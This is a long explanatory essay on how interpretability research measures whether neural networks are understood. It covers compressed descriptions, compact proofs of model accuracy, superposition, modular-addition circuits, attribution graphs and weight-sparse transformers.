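Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to test whether the subcomponents were interpretable. They gave it several texts on which a subcomponent was active and one "intruder" on which it was not, and it had to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The task should be easier when the other texts have more in common.

The researchers gave the same test to transcoders, which are simpler networks that imitate a layer of the original using a few active features. The subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained to imitate one layer at a time, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The subcomponents scored better than transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output.

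To find the intruder, the judge must notice what a group of texts has in common but doesn't need to know what the model does with that information. For example, one subcomponent is active on the word "it", and another on some forms of the verb "to be". A judge could easily pass the test for both without learning that they work together to detect phrases such as "it is". The researchers discovered this by studying how the subcomponents interact.

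In something closer to a test of comprehension, they also changed the model by hand to see whether it behaved as they expected. They found a subcomponent that helps to complete emoticons and altered its output direction so that the model would write ":o". The edit had the intended effect. For comparison, they retrained a small part of the model on examples. With 10 examples, retraining disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

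In the experiment, the researchers predicted the effect of at least one change from what they had learned about a subcomponent. But they call the example cherry-picked, since they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They had also spent a long time studying the model, so the experiment does not show how quickly anyone else could learn to make such predictions.

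### A short list of weights is not a short account of the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output. They instead minimise the description length of the weights involved, which they acknowledge is "merely a proxy measure".

Two lists of subcomponents can be equally long but not equally easy to understand. Suppose a neuron outputs zero unless its total input exceeds 1.5, and two subcomponents each contribute 1. Neither has any effect alone, but together they activate the neuron. If each instead fed its own neuron with a threshold of 0.5, each would have an effect alone. The list of necessary subcomponents has two items in both cases, but a reader can understand each item separately only in the second. In the first, the reader also has to know the threshold and how the contributions combine.

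Bushnaq and colleagues report early signs that real subcomponents interact in simpler ways than they might have, but they consider the evidence far from definitive. Their attribution graphs show which parts influenced which others, but not the rules by which the parts combine. They also say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Without one, researchers can compare two decompositions by how many parts they use, but not by how hard those parts are to follow.

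### Proofs

Another approach measures the computation directly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that small networks are accurate, and asked whether understanding the networks made the proofs shorter.

The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. Each had a single attention layer, which assigns a weight to each number in the input. The researchers found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates the output.

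Each proof in this study starts with a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. The rest of the proof is a record of that calculation for one particular network. Gross and colleagues estimate the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in this record. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure depends on running time.

The researchers created 102 proof strategies. The most direct one runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous number of operations. A much shorter one only has to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers, because if one of these networks is right on certain related inputs of this kind, it must also be right on the original input. They call this proof cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

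The sub-cubic proofs are shorter still. They treat many small numbers as a group, using the finding that small numbers get little weight. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything the researchers have not explained, so a gap in their understanding lowers the accuracy they can guarantee.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2^30 |
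| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2^22 (4.2 million) | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and Gross and colleagues round the other figures to the nearest power of two. Shorter proofs generally guarantee a lower accuracy, but two proofs of about the same length can guarantee very different accuracies, as the two sub-cubic proofs with 2.1 million operations do.

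The difference comes from how the proofs combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. Taking the worst case for each part separately means using y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, which guarantees only that the total is at least −10. The better proof first moves the average effect of y from one part to the other, so that most of it cancels. This helps because the researchers know which parts of the network vary with which numbers. The change doubles the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

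Several of the sub-cubic proofs treat the attention weights as though they depended only on the size of each number, which is nearly true. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee also tended to be higher for networks where this approximation was more faithful.

### Unexplained dimensions

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding goes into a proof by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The direct proof uses no structure and leaves about a billion dimensions unexplained. The researchers plotted this count against proof length and found a "suggestive correlation", in which longer proofs left more dimensions unexplained.

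Much of this pattern in the table comes from the large gaps between the direct, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. The pattern is less clear among the sub-cubic proofs, where the one with simplified attention is longer than the others but leaves fewer dimensions unexplained. It is also unclear how much a reader learns from a short proof. The researchers had studied the networks before they wrote the proofs, so the results mostly show that understanding helps people write short proofs. They mention learning from a proof that one part of the network hardly depends on the last number in the input, but they say the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

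Even the short proofs are too long for anyone to follow step by step. At one operation per second, 2.1 million operations would take 24 days without a break. A person could read and understand the proof's general argument, but Gross and colleagues leave its length out of their measure because it is small compared with the calculation.

The approach also has trouble with small errors that have no pattern. When the researchers replaced several of a network's matrices with simpler versions, the combined error was small in practice, but they could not give a short proof of this without knowing why the errors did not accumulate. Assuming the worst case made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for why such errors stay small. If they are right, a person could have a good idea of how a network works long before anyone could write a short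 proof that it does.

### The Toyota dispute

Bushnaq also questioned the concern with description length on his LessWrong page. He wrote that he does not understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs the idea of a combustion engine, not a blueprint of every plate and cable, and does not care how the blueprint's length compares with its accuracy. For language models, Bushnaq wanted a sketch of code that could talk and that he could write himself, without training a network.

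One of the researchers behind the compact proofs replied that this was the wrong length to think about. In the researcher's view, the thing to compress is the program trace, the full record of every step the network performs on all of its training data, rather than the blueprint, which corresponds to the network's weights. The researcher added that the scholar could follow a frame-by-frame account of the car if he already understood sparks and burning fuel. The account would eventually convince him that the car can move, and what remained "would just be fitting the explanation into their head all at once".

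The networks that pick the largest of four numbers show the difference between these lengths. Such a network has only 8,320 weights, so its blueprint is already short. A person could read it in a day without learning how the network works, so the reply is right that shortening the list of weights is not the main problem. The trace is much longer, because running the network on every input takes about 141 trillion operations. The compact proofs shorten it to a few million operations, and the researchers needed to understand the network to do this.

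However, a person would remember that the network gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it. This summary is the counterpart of the combustion engine here. It lets a reader predict almost every output and foresee that making all the weights equal would ruin the answer. The network gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong on average, and the full trace contains every one of these errors, but the summary doesn't identify them. Making the explanation small enough to hold in mind is also most of the difficulty for a human reader, though the reply treats it as a minor remaining step.

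Another commenter doubted that a large language model has anything like a combustion engine. They guessed that a short sketch of the kind Bushnaq wanted might exist but would be disappointing, and that an illuminating account might be extremely complex. Someone else asked how many lines of code Bushnaq would accept and how much worse than GPT-4 the program could be. He would need to answer both questions before anyone could tell whether a sketch had succeeded.

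## Short descriptions that people cannot follow

A short, exact description can still be useless to its reader, for example because it takes too many steps to carry out, its parts mean nothing on their own, or it relies on concepts the reader doesn't have.

### A description that takes too long to run

A network's weights start as random numbers, and a training script adjusts them step by step to fit the data. If training is deterministic, the final weights depend only on the script, the data and the random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. Anyone who already has the data can therefore describe the network exactly by giving the script and the seed. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights.

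The 124 million weights of a model the size of GPT-2 small take up 248 MB at two bytes each. If its training script takes 30 kilobytes, the script is about 8,000 times shorter. This comparison leaves out the training data, which would usually take more space than the weights, and treats the software that runs the script as part of the reference language. The same script can also produce different weights on different runs, because computers round intermediate results and parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A description of one particular network then has to specify the order of addition or list corrections to the script's output.

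With those conditions met, the script is more accurate than any sparse autoencoder, because it reproduces every weight. But someone who has studied the script still can't work out what the model would write after a given sentence without running it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, or about 7.4 × 10^18 operations for 10 billion tokens. At one operation per second, a person would need about 236 billion years. Using the finished weights takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a person working at the same speed would still need about eight years for each token.

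### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of how much computation a short description leaves undone. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes the logical depth of an object as the plausible number of computational steps in its history. A later post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), defines it as follows:

An object x is *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that computes x in time less than d is compressible by at least s bits.

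A program is compressible by s bits if a program s bits shorter can generate it. If x is deep, every program that produces it quickly is compressible by at least s bits. The definition considers all programs, not only the shortest, because a program one bit longer might run much faster.

A string of a million zeros is shallow, since a short loop prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because no program for them is much shorter than the list itself, and printing a list is quick. The second million digits of pi may be deep. They look random, but a small program can calculate pi, discard the first million digits and print the next million. Bennett says nobody has proved these digits deep, because somebody might still find a small program that is also fast.

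He also defines depth relative to something the reader already has. An object y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program for computing y from x is slow. Here, y is the list of weights and x is the training data. The fastest program prints the weights, but it takes 248 MB, and the script could save almost all of that. Starting from a half-trained copy would halve the running time, but the copy also takes 248 MB. To show that the weights are deep, we would have to prove that no short program computes them quickly from the data, which is as hard as it is for pi.

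A training script and its data completely determine the weights, so a reader who has both lacks no information, only the result of a very long computation. Bennett's depth measures that computation separately from the number of bits, whereas epiplexity, a newer measure, is defined for a reader with limited computing time.

An extreme case is Omega, which Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Its first 20 binary digits are enough to determine which 20-bit programs stop. There may be up to a million such programs, so a list of the answers could take a million bits, far more than the 20 digits. To use the digits, one runs all programs side by side and adds up the probabilities of those that have stopped. Once the total reaches the number given by the 20 digits, any 20-bit program still running will never stop. But nobody can use this description,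 because the wait grows faster than any function a computer could calculate as the number of digits increases.

Depth does not measure readability, though, because someone who has the finished weights already has the result of the long computation and still can't read them.

### Parts that mean nothing alone

A zip program can shorten "the cat sat on the mat, the cat sat on the rug" by keeping the first half and replacing the second with an instruction to go back 24 characters, copy 19, and add "rug". Anyone who sees only this instruction cannot tell what the second half says.

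Zip programs also give common symbols shorter codewords and leave no gaps between codewords. If e is 0, t is 10 and a is 110, then "eat" becomes 011010. A reader who begins at the third bit sees 1010 and decodes it as "tt", with no sign of an error.

This happens because the code has little redundancy. A text is redundant if some of it is predictable from the rest, as in "th_ c_t s_t". Redundancy takes up space, but it also helps a reader see where one word ends, guess an unfamiliar word and notice a misprint. An efficient code removes it. Bennett's post gives the argument for the extreme case. The shortest program for anything must itself be almost incompressible, since otherwise a still shorter program would exist. It therefore looks as random as a string of coin tosses. Finding an error is one of the tests of comprehension, and a reader can't do it by inspection if almost any change produces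 another plausible description.

A description can have no redundancy and still be easy to follow. A record of 100 coin tosses is incompressible, but anyone can read the 37th toss without the others because each toss has its own place. A description becomes hard to follow when the reader needs one part to reconstruct another, or when it stores several things in the same place.

### Superposition

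Neural networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. A layer with 768 activations has room for only 768 features in directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more, some of the directions overlap.

For example, three features can fit into two activations if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction and replacing any negative result with zero.

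- If only A is active, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the next layer recovers A exactly.
- If A and B are both active, each reads 0.5. The next layer gets the right features at half their strength.
- If all three are active, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as if none were.

If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 0.03% of inputs, so the network rarely makes these errors. But neither activation alone reliably shows which features are active. If the first is −0.5, either B or C could be active. If the second is 0, the input could contain A alone, none of the features, or B and C together.

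This kind of packing works best for rare features. In the toy models of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks stored more features per dimension as the features became rarer. The networks that stored more were also easier to fool with slightly altered inputs, with a correlation of about 0.99.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) makes the link with compression exact by defining superposition as encoding more than a layer could hold without interference. Its method uses the activity of an SAE to estimate how many neurons would be enough to transmit the features without loss. If a layer has 512 neurons and the estimate is 800, the layer is in superposition. Researchers had expected that training a network to resist altered inputs would always reduce superposition. It did when the task was hard for the size of the network, but when the task was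 easy, the number of features could grow. This suggests the relation in the toy models is not a general rule. The estimate also depends on how accurate the SAE is.

An SAE partly undoes the packing for a human reader, who can understand its features one at a time if they satisfy independent additivity.

### Concepts that the reader lacks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the others right.

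They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network first represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and then combines them using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

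The score is highest when c equals a + b, give or take a multiple of 113, because the cosine of zero is 1. The network adds up the scores for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The arithmetic is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Adding 8 and 7 starts with their angles, 240 and 210 degrees. The cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The score for c is therefore sin(30c°), which is highest at c = 3. This is correct, since 15 wraps round to 3. But 2 and 4 score almost as highly, so it helps to add a second frequency, at which each hour counts as 150 degrees.

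| Answer c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frequency | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Second frequency | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

No other answer scores above zero. The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. With 113 numbers and a single frequency, it would lead by only about 0.0015.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Its predictions became considerably worse when they removed any of the five frequencies, and better when they removed all the others. A weighted sum of five cosines also accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

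The description is very short for someone who knows trigonometry. The network has about 227,000 weights, but specifying which five of the 56 distinct frequencies it uses takes only about 22 bits, and the sizes of the five waves take a few more. The identities take no bits if the reader already knows them. A reader who doesn't know what a sine is would first need a definition, the two identities and some reason to believe them, which could easily take a chapter.

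*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) translates the account into adding numbers on a clock and then winding back by every possible answer, on several dials that turn at different speeds. This translation is enough to explain why 8 and 7 make 3, but not to predict the effect of every change to the network. Suppose that a one-frequency network followed the identities literally and somebody deleted the term sin(wa) sin(wb). In the example, the cosine would change from 0 to 0.43, the score for 2 would rise to 1.08, and the score for 3 would stay at 1, so the network would output 2. A reader can work this out from the formulas but not from the clock story, which does not mention the deleted term.

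The choice of concepts can also determine whether researchers see a short description. Networks can learn to multiply and take the remainder, but the usual Fourier analysis of such a network shows a dense mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the mixture appears because this analysis is meant for addition. The Fourier analysis for multiplication shows only a few frequencies, and the network works by reducing multiplication to addition.

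The trick is to multiply by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3^0 to 3^5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 has an exponent. To multiply 6 by 4, add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The exponents repeat every 6, so 7 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 3^1, or 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 24 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. A reader who doesn't know about these exponents sees only the dense mixture in the same network.

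### Later accounts of modular addition

Nanda and colleagues showed what enters and leaves the network's middle layer, but they did not explain how its neurons turn the input into the output. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for a related type of network, which other researchers had said used a "pizza" algorithm instead of the "clock" described above.

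A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. For 8 and 7, the average lies at 225 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 1 and 7, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. Yip and colleagues found that the network compensates with weaker waves at twice the main frequency.

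They explain the doubling by numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral equal to ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), where k now includes the factor 2π/p and p is the number of possible answers. In the main network they studied, this approximation was off by 3% to 5%. The explanation is more complete than the earlier one, but readers need some calculus as well as trigonometry to follow it.

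The clock itself is now in doubt. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks and found that those thought to use clocks were nearly the same as those thought to use pizzas. Both add the two points in their first layer. They conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. If they are right, the trigonometric identities still describe the network's result, but not how the network computes it.

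High explained variance alone cannot show which algorithm a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock's formulas explained 81% of the variance in artificial pizza data, and the pizza's formulas did equally well on artificial clock data. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is therefore good evidence that the network uses waves, but weaker evidence about how it combines them.

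Other accounts use different concepts. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, relate the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that certain sets of remainders identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates, and the correct answer is in every set. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the neurons to voters who are each biased but are right as a majority. Someone who knows number theory may find the first account shorter. Almost anyone can follow the idea of a vote, but that idea alone leaves out which neurons favour which answers.

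### Whether a training script explains anything

Someone might object that a training script does not explain a network, because it is unfaithful to the network's internal steps. It describes how the weights got their values, but the reader wants to know what the network does with an input.

This objection seems right, but counting bits does not support it. Including the activations in the data D was supposed to penalise a false account of the internal steps. The script avoids this penalty because it gives the exact weights, from which anyone can calculate every activation without error. To exclude the script, we need a stricter requirement, such as that the steps in the description correspond to the steps the network takes on an input.

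Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can say how a trained network recognises a cat. They claim that researchers understand the training code much better than the trained network, and that this helps them build variants and predict what will happen. For example, someone who reads the script can predict that a model trained without any French text will write poor French. This is real understanding of how networks learn, but it doesn't explain how the trained network recognises a cat. Lillicrap and Kording also don't treat compactness as sufficient for understanding, noting that researchers have compressed object-recognition networks to about 100,000 free parameters without making them understandable to people.

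So the training script fails as an explanation of the trained network, but even a faithful description can fail if it takes too long to run. *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes a program that plays perfect chess. It lists every continuation of the game, marks the final positions as wins, losses or draws, and works backwards, assuming each player always chooses the best outcome available. These are the steps the program actually takes, and most people could understand them from one paragraph. But there are 20 first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three, and there are soon too many sequences for any computer to handle. A reader would know that the program never throws away a win, but could not say why it prefers one opening move to another.

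The stricter requirement also excludes a zipped copy of the weights, since the network does not compute with the compressed data. The requirement does not exclude superposition, because the overlapping directions are in the activations, and an exact record of the network's internal steps includes them.

The objection does not rule out the modular addition example either. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the middle layer works, and they may have been wrong about how the network reaches its answer. But the more faithful account by Yip and colleagues requires more mathematics, so correcting the description has made it harder to follow.

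## Long descriptions that people can follow

Making a description longer can also make it easier to follow. For example, here is a compact rule for leap years in Python, where % gives the remainder after division:

```
y%4<1 and(y%100>0 or y%400<1)
```

The same rule takes about five times as many characters in this version:

```
fourth_year = year % 4 == 0
century = year % 100 == 0
fourth_century = year % 400 == 0
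leap_year = fourth_year and (not century or fourth_century)
```

The names describe what each test is for. The intermediate results are visible, so a reader can see that 1900 is a fourth year and a century but not a fourth century, and therefore not a leap year. Each of the first three lines makes sense without the others, and someone checking the rule about centuries knows which line to read. The redundancy also helps readers spot mistakes that would look correct in the short version. If somebody types 40 instead of 400 in the long version, the calculation no longer matches the name "fourth_century".

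Length alone does not make a description easier to follow. Repeating the third line ten times would make the rule longer but no clearer, and a misleading name could confuse readers more than a single letter would.

### An attribution graph for one prompt

Researchers have tried to describe language models in the same way, with named parts and visible intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced one another and the output on a single input. In one example, an 18-layer language model was given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG".

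A transformer contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The researchers first replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network with up to 10 million features trained to imitate those layers. Each feature can contribute to all later layers, so one feature can stand in for a chain of near-copies. On a set of test prompts, the model with the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. For any one prompt, the researchers therefore added corrections that restore the original output exactly. These appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

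They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's input is a simple sum. If two features with activities of 2 and 1 connect to a third with weights of 0.3 and −0.1, they contribute 0.6 and −0.1, and the third feature's input is 0.5. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. Only about a hundred features are active on each token, but even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows.

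The next step is to prune the graph by keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. The researchers ignore the signs of the arrows, scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply along each path. If feature X provides half of the output's input, and feature Y provides 40% of X's, the path from Y through X has a strength of 0.2. If A is the matrix of scaled arrows, the total influence over paths of every length is

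A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

Ameisen and colleagues give figures for another acronym prompt at four levels of pruning. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. The last column shows the number of pairs of nodes that an arrow could join.

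| Nodes kept | Completeness | Pairs of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 | 1,485 |
| 27 | 0.58 | 351 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, while reducing it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12. The smallest graph is the easiest to read, but it leaves out a lot.

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers simplify them by hand. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. For this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with D, so the researchers put the three features in one box, which they call a supernode. They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

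The final diagram has three main paths. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to a box for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and all three boxes lead to one for writing "DAG". Other boxes represent being in an acronym and having already written the N. A reader can follow one path at a time, and an interactive version shows a feature's details only on request.

To test the diagram, the researchers reversed the activity of one box at a time. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the box for writing "DA", which matches the arrows in the diagram. The test is fairly lenient because they tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect on the output. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the hand-made diagram explains, since it often leaves out parts that are necessary for the behaviour but that they find boring.

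### How often the graphs help

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person takes a few hours to understand one of these circuits, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The researchers say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. If each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, one satisfying account takes about 12 hours of work. The specialists who invented the graphs also judged them, so we don't know how long other readers would take or how much they would understand.

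Some of the failures occur because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model picked that word, presumably because "Aunt" came before it. When the model chose 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how the model recognised the correct option. Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. In a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

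A feature's name can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Looking only at examples of text, they had mistaken a feature of this kind for one that represents any sum ending in 5. Someone who believed that name would expect the feature to be active on 37 + 58, where it should not be. The researchers discovered such mistakes by checking every two-digit addition, but most features can't be checked on every relevant input.

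The addition graph helped predict some changes but not others. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed and the first did not, as the separate paths in the graph suggest. The model does not seem to have reached 98 by adding 9 to itself, because by the same logic reversing the final 9 in 59 should give 92, and the model answered 91.

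Two months after publishing the method, Anthropic released software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for several popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs out of parts of a model's weights instead of transcoder features. These parts include the weights that determine which tokens the model attends to, so the researchers can study a step the earlier graphs didn't explain. But they still traced paths by hand for only a few prompts, and they say a full picture will require automation.

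### Networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

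They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a set standard while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron or a similarly small unit, and each edge is one nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text equally well.

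One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. A "quote detector" neuron activates on both kinds of opening mark, and a "quote type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the text, where that type determines the closing mark.

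Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares this average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. But after 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, and the circuit predicts one closing bracket instead of two.

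Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete network. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before an ordinary list. This is good evidence of comprehension, because they used the description to predict new cases. However, they chose the three circuits they studied closely because those circuits looked simple, and each still took about a day.

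Some individual weights can be understood too. *Weight-sparse transformers* did not establish how many, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested this on the coding network and several other models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks could be explained individually, far more than in dense networks. The paper also notes that a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation of its role in one circuit may not apply in another.

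The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think this rules out training the most capable models this way. As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the activations that represent the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark.

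### Whether a sparse network is a shorter description

For a single task, the sparse network gives a shorter description, because its circuit has fewer edges. For the whole network, either the sparse or the dense version could be shorter to describe. Suppose a sparse network has a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero. Specifying the position of one nonzero weight takes about 30 bits, and its value might take another 16, so describing the network takes about 46 million bits. If the compute needed to run a network is proportional to its total number of weights, including zeros, a dense network of the same ability has between 1 million and 10 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, describing the dense network takes between 16 million and 160 million bits.

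The effect of making a sparse network larger is clearer. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the network became more capable and its circuits became smaller. In the example, making the network four times larger would add two bits to the position of each nonzero weight, or two million bits in total. The full description would be longer, but the circuit for each task would be easier to follow because the larger network has room to represent different concepts separately.

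### Influence is not computation

An attribution graph leaves out the rules for combining its parts, even when every label is right. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that explaining the graph is not the same as explaining the computation, because nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

Suppose two features each have an activity of 2 and together produce an output of 4. The output could be their sum or their product, and in both cases each feature would account for half of the influence. If one feature drops to zero, the sum becomes 2 but the product becomes 0. A reader with only the graph could not predict which would happen.

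In the Anthropic graphs, the rule is partly known. Each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the sum is above a threshold. But this holds only while attention and some other quantities stay fixed, and the real model recalculates them whenever the input changes.

The strengths can be wrong as well. Bushnaq and colleagues measure influence with gradients, which describe the effect of a tiny change. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and a feature raises one token's score by 10, giving that token 99.995% of the attention. Weakening the feature slightly would barely change that share, so the gradient method attributes only about 0.05 percentage points to the feature. Removing the feature would make the scores equal and reduce the token's share to 50%.

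### Parts, cases and the whole network

People who call a network readable may mean its parts, one case or the whole network. A part, such as the quote detector, is readable if a person can tell what it responds to and what it does. A case is readable if a person can follow how the parts produced one output, as in the "DAG" diagram. The whole network is readable only if a person can do this for any input, including inputs nobody has studied. The bracket circuit is between a case and the whole, since it covers many inputs but only one decision.

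Readable cases may be hard to combine because the model can use different features for the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Someone who had learned the graph for one of these prompts might have to learn new features for the next.

The researchers had more success when they studied only the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections among the features active on these 10,000 problems made sense. But the 18-layer model has 2,931 features that are prominent on such problems. At one minute per feature, a reader would need about 49 hours to look at them all, without studying any connections.

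To make explanations of separate cases add up, Bushnaq and colleagues rely on their rule that removing any combination of unnecessary components should leave the output unchanged. Let S₁ be the set of weight components needed for input x₁, and S₂ the set needed for x₂. If f(x | S) is the output when only the components in S remain, then

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

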